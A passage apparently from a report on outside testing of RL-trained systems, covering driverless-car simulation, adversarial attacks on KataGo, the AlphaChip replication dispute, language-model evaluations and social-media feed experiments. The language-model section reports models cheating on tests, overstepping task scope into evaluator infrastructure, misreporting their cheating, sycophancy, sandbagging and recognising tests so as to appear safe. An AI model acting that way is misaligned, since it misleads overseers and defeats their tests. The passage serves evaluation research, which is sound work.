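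Over about 3,500 laps in simulation, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. The human rate is one every 333,000 miles, about a thousand times lower. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the simulator counts even contacts at under 5 miles per hour and people do not report every minor bump, but this could hardly account for a thousandfold gap.

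The laps also exposed faults that the exam had missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic signals.

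### From the simulator to the road

Liu and colleagues name the quality of simulated sensor data as one of two main reasons why results from their simulator might not carry over to real streets. They avoided this problem by giving Autoware the true positions of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, so the test left out crashes that start with a camera or lidar missing something. They could do this because Autoware is open. An outsider testing a commercial car with closed software would have to convincingly simulate what its sensors receive.

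The other reason is that the simulated drivers reproduce how people crash into one another, but people may treat a driverless car differently, for example by cutting in more often because they expect it to brake. Matching Michigan's crash rate is a check on the simulated human drivers and does not establish that the simulator can predict an automated car's crash rate. A stronger check would be to test a car that already has a long public record and compare its simulated crash rate with its real one.

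These gaps matter more when the result is close. If the simulator were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware's crash rate would still be at least a hundred times the human rate, and the conclusion that it is unready to drive unsupervised would stand. But for a car that crashes about as often as people do, being wrong by a factor of two could reverse the conclusion.

Noise tests like those in *CORE-RL* show how much random error a policy tolerates, but many real errors are systematic. For example, a camera that faces low sun on the same stretch of road every evening gives the policy the same wrong information each time, and random noise does not reproduce that.

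Track tests use a real vehicle. The Michigan team installed Autoware in a Lincoln and drove it around the Mcity site among virtual cars. The team again bypassed the perception module and again saw various crashes. In one, a virtual car ran a red light and Autoware braked too late.

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, this time using the car's own sensors. Remote-controlled platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The researchers added only a satellite positioning receiver to the Tesla and needed no data from the company. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left in front of it and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. The cases tested two of the skills that Autoware had failed in simulation, but ten cases support only a weak conclusion. Even if they had been independent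 random trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 26%. The test is evidence that this Tesla could handle such situations at about 20 miles per hour, and that outsiders can run such a test without the maker's help.

### Training an opponent to find a weakness

Board games have no such gap, because the game is the same in testing and in use. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned with RL by playing against itself, and it played far better than any human. The researchers trained a second policy solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could submit any board position to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but they had no direct access to its weights. When planning a move, their policy used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It trained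 first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first opponent to emerge from training won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this patched version and found a deeper weakness. The new opponent got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move before the capture.

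More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the ring strategy still won most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The strategy won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, already a superhuman level, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The program that plays it is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the program's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

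Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary play had not exposed it because good players have no reason to try such a strange strategy. Finding it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but began winning again after the researchers trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences: this training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. New opponents beat all three. The table gives the win rates of opponents using the ring strategy, including one figure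 from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version attacked | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
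| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One opponent beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against variations that a human player would handle just as easily. Training on ring positions did not stop a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An opponent using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. A developer who fixes a reported failure and then repeats the same test may therefore see a perfect score while the underlying weakness remains, so the evaluator has to search for new failures after the fix.

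The games on the public server are direct evidence about KataGo as people used it, although the newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They do not measure how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games, which is clearly very rarely. For other RL systems, how much a hidden weakness matters depends on who might look for it. A trading program's rivals would profit from finding one, while most drivers have no wish to crash into a driverless car. Keeping a system closed gives only partial protection, because an attack developed against another system may still work on it. The ring strategy, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

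### Repeating a developer's experiment

Outsiders can also test a company's claim by repeating its experiment, but a dispute over Google's chip-design software shows how hard it is to do this fairly. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an RL method, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. The policy places one block at a time, and its reward is the negative of a "proxy cost" that combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Engineers learn a layout's real quality only after other software has placed and wired the remaining parts.

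In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared Google's method with human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing. They concluded that annealing and human experts did better than Google's method. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a dead end.

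Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined their results with those of an unpublished internal Google study, which had also favoured annealing. He accused the *Nature* team of selective reporting and of publishing work that others could not reproduce. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reject these charges. They write that Markov did not disclose that he had co-authored the internal study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and colleagues also have an interest, because they created the method. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and in September 2024 published an addendum that did not change its findings.

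Their more useful objections concern the experiment itself. Goldie and colleagues point out that the 2023 comparison skipped pre-training, in which the policy trains on other chips before working on the one in the test. In their own work on a processor called Ariane, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. The comparison also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of Google's 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. It stopped some training runs early, and its chips used older manufacturing processes than Google's.

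The revised study addresses most of this. Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. They raised the number of collecting programs to 256 and kept 8 GPUs, citing Google's advice that this set-up was adequate. On Google's public version of Ariane, they obtained a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had posted, which is good evidence that they were running the method properly. Annealing did better still, with a proxy cost of 0.750.

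Across nine combinations of chip and manufacturing process, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and Google's method in three. The pre-trained version beat annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine, but usually needed more wire. The following results are for one large processor, BlackParrot, in a 7-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column, and the computing figures count one GPU as ten ordinary processors.

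| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, from scratch | 1.044 | 11.4 | 2,044 | 18,800 |
| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 | 1,449 | 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 | 425 | 780 |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 | 357 | – |

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. It improved every measure of quality here, but not enough to beat annealing on this chip. The human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but produced the best finished chip, which suggests that the reward is a poor guide to what engineers want. Cheng and colleagues found the same when they compared 30 of the RL method's layouts for one chip. The rank correlation with proxy cost was 0.40 for wire length and less than 0.1 for the timing measures, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no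 relation. However, all 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, and the relation might look stronger over a wider range.

A fair replication has to run the method as its developer describes it, including any earlier training, and give it enough computing power to finish learning. It should first reproduce a result the developer has published, because otherwise a poor score may only reflect a mistake in the set-up. It also needs repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues found that one run of Google's method could learn normally while another, with identical settings on the same machine, failed completely. The rival methods should get equal scrutiny. The team improved its annealing program between versions of the study, which is legitimate for finding out which method works best today, but less so for judging whether the method in the 2021 paper beat the alternatives of its time. To address this for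 commercial software, the team also tested a 2019 version on one chip, and it did about as well as the later ones.

The developer has obligations as well. By November 2025 Google had still not released all the data and code behind the *Nature* paper. Its software included components that outsiders could run but not read, so Cheng and colleagues had to reconstruct how two of them worked. In 2023 critics could fairly fault them for leaving out pre-training, but Google had not yet published its pre-training scripts.

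The revised study is strong evidence that the published method does not generally beat good annealing on public designs, but much weaker evidence about the chips Google makes. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out a newer option that combines RL with another placement technique, and they had no access to the designs of Google's AI processors, on which the company trains and uses the method. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used the method's layouts for 10, 15 and then 25 blocks in three successive generations of those processors. This growing use suggests that Google's engineers find the layouts worthwhile, but without the designs, outsiders cannot check how much better the layouts are than the alternatives.

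## Outside tests of language models trained with reinforcement learning

Outside evaluators usually have to work with the finished language model. They send it tasks through an interface, then record and judge what it does. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can retrain one of its language models the way Cheng and colleagues retrained Google's chip-design policy.

### From task to report

An evaluator first agrees on access with the developer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), a guide to running the model as a coding agent and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, so METR had somewhat more than black-box access.

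The evaluator then designs tasks, preferably ones that a program can score. In the cyber tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. Written rules set out what the model may attack. A correct flag shows that the model reached the goal, but not how it got there.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The evaluator also sets a budget, usually a cap on time, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In one cyber exercise with seven models, AISI ran the agents on isolated virtual machines, switched off the developers' filters and left internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it. Such realism carries risks, and in one routine cyber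 evaluation AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. They then read the transcripts, often with the help of software, to check that the task worked and that the successes were genuine. The simplest summary is the pass rate. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve of the form

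P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and β is 1, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 24-hour tasks.

A test report should describe the test conditions as well as the score. Before giving the cyber results from its joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 with UK AISI, US AISI (2024) described the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, how it handled uncertainty and how it reviewed transcripts. Developers may also see a report before it is published, and OpenAI had to approve the one by METR.

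### Reward hacking during the tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, METR measured how often models exploited a task's scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, where it could usually see the scoring code, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. The rate of reward hacking therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

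A year later, reward hacking made METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
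|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of handling the runs in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes can overstate it. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, on the question that mattered most for safety, that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

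AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks. AISI counted any attempt to break the rules or go outside a task's scope as cheating, whether or not it worked. It ran 475 tests per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), and used another language model to search the transcripts. Because that model may have missed some attempts, the reported rates are minimums. All five models attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

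When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating. In one test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure and triggered a security alert.

AISI saw no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It thinks the details of training matter more, but five models are too few to settle that. Older test scores may also need checking. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has built a tool to search its past transcripts for successes that were really cheating.

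These studies measure only how finished models behave, so they cannot show that RL caused the behavior. Showing that requires comparing the same model at different points in its training.

### Whether RL makes a model follow its grader

Apollo Research, an AI-safety group, made such a comparison together with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can seek reward without cheating if its grader rewards honest work. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model trying to satisfy the grader then behaves exactly like one trying to satisfy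 the user.

The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about what different parties prefer. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while the company's leadership wants single ones. A second set reverses the preferences. The team trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the two copies behaved. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

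gap = R(grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it),

where R is the share of answers that contain the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents must name a second party. When the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please the user. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so a model could not copy an example.

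Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used. The first experiments concerned three harmless choices of coding style. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairings of four parties and two directions of preference. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

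Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gap between the two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any instruction they had read about. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

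The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then received a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
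|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The first belief made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high as the second did at the early checkpoint, and 68 times as high at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the fictional grader that rewards finished tasks did not create the dishonesty. The large change came from the opposite belief, which made the model keep its word. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to earn reward, and behave differently once that expectation changes.

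To check the method, the researchers used models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained two models with RL until they cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method did less well with a model the team had trained to please users. That model appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

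The study is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, though there was no matching run without RL for comparison. The team examined other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and found that none was enough to explain the growth. But the study covered only one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the model in other ways. It was also only partly an outside test, because an OpenAI employee did most of the training and nobody could repeat the o3 experiments without the company's unreleased checkpoints.

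### What success and failure prove

A model that passes a test without cheating has the tested capability under the conditions of that test, but a model that fails may still have it. AISI's tests of hacking skills show both cases.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it. The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2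 Astra's median cost as $168 and median time as 15.4 hours.

An evaluator can apply the zero-failure bound in reverse here, and 12 successful runs in a row are enough to show that success was not a fluke. If the chance of success on each run were below 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, some Windows defences were off, and the latest software patches predated September 2026. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test shows that these models can break into a network like this without human help, but it did not measure how often they would succeed against an alert security team or how much help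 an ordinary user could get from the public versions.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even 12 failures in 12 independent attempts would only put its success rate below 22% for that scaffold and budget. A small number of attempts can easily miss a real capability. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier, weakly defended range in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing no success.

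AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing also changes its measured capability. As The Decoder explained in its coverage of that work, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a minimum estimate of the model's capability. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens on Zero Energy. When AISI tested several older models on the earlier range, it capped most runs at 10 million. With that cap, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half its runs on Zero Energy.

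Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Zero Energy presents different targets, so its result is compatible with Irregular's, but it would have been wrong to take the failure on the "Elite" challenges as proof that the model could not get past strong defences. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous therefore has to show that the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.

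### A fault that users found first

Tests can also miss a fault because nobody is looking for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of sycophancy, in which the model flattered them and endorsed plainly bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), traced the problem partly to RL. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate answers that agree with them highly, so the new reward could favour agreement over accuracy. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

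OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. The live trial could miss sycophancy for the same reason the reward could, because both depended on whether people liked the answers at the time.

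Users needed only ordinary access to notice the sycophancy, and it helped that there were many of them. They could not have identified the cause, because only OpenAI knew how it had changed the reward. Researchers can now test for sycophancy directly. An AISI study published in April 2026 found that how users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is.

### Models that recognise a test

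Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. More capable models have appeared since.

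A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. Højmark and colleagues also examined this, in tests they designed to reveal reward-seeking. Two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. These rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

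A model that recognises a test can produce the result the evaluator hopes to see. In one of the team's examples, GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between the user's preferred coding style and the grader's, treated it as a test and chose the user's. An evaluator looking only at the score would count this as good behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model might act more honestly or cooperatively than usual if it infers that it must appear safe to be released.

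A reassuring test result is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. AISI has a set of 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Suppose a model behaved well in all of them. If each counted as an independent trial, the zero-failure bound would put its rate of sabotage below about 1%. But if the model recognised four-fifths of the scenarios as tests, and always behaved well when it did, only about 59 would be informative and the bound would rise to 5%. If the most dangerous scenarios were also the easiest to recognise, the remaining ones would reveal little about serious sabotage. AISI advises caution about its results from these scenarios because of evaluation awareness and the limited range of behaviour they cover.

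How often a model mentions being tested does not reliably show how often it recognises a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned them less. METR drew some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

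Evaluation awareness has less effect on evidence that a model can do something. Recognising a test does not enable a model to break into a network, but a model that recognises one could deliberately fail, which researchers call sandbagging. This is another reason to treat success as stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it cannot.

### What deeper access would add

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on black-box tests in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An evaluator who can only send inputs has to search for rare failures largely by trial and error. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Black-box results also do little to help developers find the cause of a fault.

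An evaluator with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, and try those first. The evaluator can also look for internal activity that the model's written reasoning does not reflect. Anthropic has done this with its own models, and Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

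Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, can reveal whether a safeguard has removed an ability or only suppressed it. Developers of protein-design models whose weights anyone can download had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found this safeguard effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. An evaluator who could only query the models would have seen that the filtering was effective but could not have tested whether it withstood fine-tuning.

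Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. The sycophancy episode shows why this access is useful, because a change to the reward explained the model's behavior.

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models' weights. According to the 2024 paper, evaluators would not need a copy of the weights, since they could run white-box tests through a secure interface or on the company's premises. Methods for reading a model's internal activity are also still imperfect. A signal that seems to track awareness of a test might instead track something else, such as an unusual style of prompt.

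Black-box tests have produced much of the useful outside evidence. Without inspecting any weights, AISI established that two models could break into a hardened network, and METR and AISI both caught models cheating. Such tests also examine the behaviour that people will encounter, and other evaluators can repeat them more easily. A black-box success is usually enough to show that a model can do something.

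The argument for deeper access is strongest when someone claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency. White-box tests cannot prove this either, but they can rule out some explanations for a good result, such as a filter that hides the model's behaviour. Although METR's own evidence comes mostly from tests through an interface, it says that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether continued training is making models better behaved or only better at evading monitoring. It says that answering this question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

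## Field experiments on live feeds without the company's help

An evaluator can learn a lot about a language model by sending it tasks. With a feed, the main concern is how weeks or months of scrolling affect its users. Measuring that takes a field experiment, which randomly assigns real users to different feeds during ordinary use. Outsiders usually need the platform's help to run one, but such collaboration is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

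Researchers have found two ways to run experiments on live feeds without the company's help. They can pay people to change a setting that the platform already offers, or ask people to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears on the screen.

These experiments test for social harms, such as hostility between supporters of rival parties or shifts in political opinion caused by a company's ranking choices. They test the whole feed, however the company built it, and none of them shows that X, Facebook or Reddit trained its feed with RL.

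### Paying people to change a setting

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "For you" tab showed posts that the company's algorithm had picked and ordered, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for a final survey, which 4,965 of them completed.

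About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The study therefore contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

The researchers combined questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On single questions, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on called the investigations into Trump unacceptable,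 against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In the same two groups, 41% and 33% viewed Ukraine's president negatively.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Switching the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.017 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. A small sample is unlikely to explain this result, since this experiment had three times as many participants as the other. The confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a liberal shift close to the size of the conservative shift in the other experiment.

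### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people followed. Some participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations supplied 11% and 27%, respectively.

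People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed them. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

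The same mechanism would explain why people who had long used the algorithm did not change their views when they left it. They had already chosen whom to follow, and they kept following much the same types of account after the switch.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the study did not test it directly. Its two experiments involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to remove such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. A stronger test would turn the algorithmic feed on for one group of people and then, weeks later, turn it off for a random half of them.

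If an algorithm's earlier effects persist after it is turned off, an experiment that only turns it off can miss them. That may be why an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election found no political effect from replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones.

### From the feed people were given to the feed they used

The figure of 0.124 is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, including people who ignored the instruction. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who follow instructions may differ from those who do not. But it usually understates the feed's effect on people who use it.

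In the final survey, 85.4% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues treat the other 14.6% as having used the opposite feed. On that basis, 85.4% of the people assigned to the algorithm used it, and so did 14.6% of the people assigned to the chronological feed. Assignment therefore raised the use of the algorithm by 70.8 percentage points, and the effect on the people whose feed it changed is

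0.124 / (0.854 − 0.146) = 0.124 / 0.708 ≈ 0.175 standard deviations.

Dividing by 0.854 alone would give 0.145, which is too low because it assumes that nobody in the chronological group used the algorithm. The confidence interval widens in proportion to the estimate, to roughly 0.06 to 0.30, so the adjustment increases the estimate without strengthening the evidence that an effect exists.

The calculation depends on several assumptions beyond random assignment:

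- The assignment affected opinions only by changing which feed people used. This would fail if being paid to switch feeds made some people think harder about political bias on X.
- Nobody did the opposite of what they were told whichever feed they were given.
- One participant's feed did not affect another participant's opinions.
- Each person used a single feed throughout. In reality, someone who strayed a third of the time could still report keeping to the assignment "most of the time".
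- The compliance rate was the same in every group. The 85.4% covers all participants, but people who had to change their usual feed may have complied less than people who only had to keep it.

The last two assumptions affect the size of the estimated effect. The extension recorded 89.2% of its users on the assigned feed, which would give an effect of 0.158. If assignment had changed the feed of only 60% of people, the effect would be 0.207. Gauthier and colleagues made the adjustment with a regression that treats the two starting groups separately, and they describe the results as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects.

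The adjusted figure applies only to people who would use whichever feed they were assigned, not to those who would stay on their favourite feed regardless.

### Reordering the feed in the browser

A platform's settings let researchers compare only the feeds it offers, but a browser extension lets them test their own ranking. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and provides code for it.

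When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests a batch of about 35 posts from the company's server. The extension intercepts the reply before the page displays it and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server. A program there scores the posts and reorders them, and the page then shows the new list as if it had come from X. The control group's posts are also sent to the researchers' server but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long. In the team's own experiment, the wait averaged about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it afterwards.

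The extension receives only the posts the platform has already selected, so it can move a post down more easily than it can add a new one at the top. Researchers who want to add posts have to write them, collect them from public accounts or borrow them from other participants' feeds. The platform's algorithm also keeps learning during the experiment. If the extension hides angry posts and the user stops reacting to them as a result, the platform may start sending fewer. The measured effect then includes the platform's response to the intervention.

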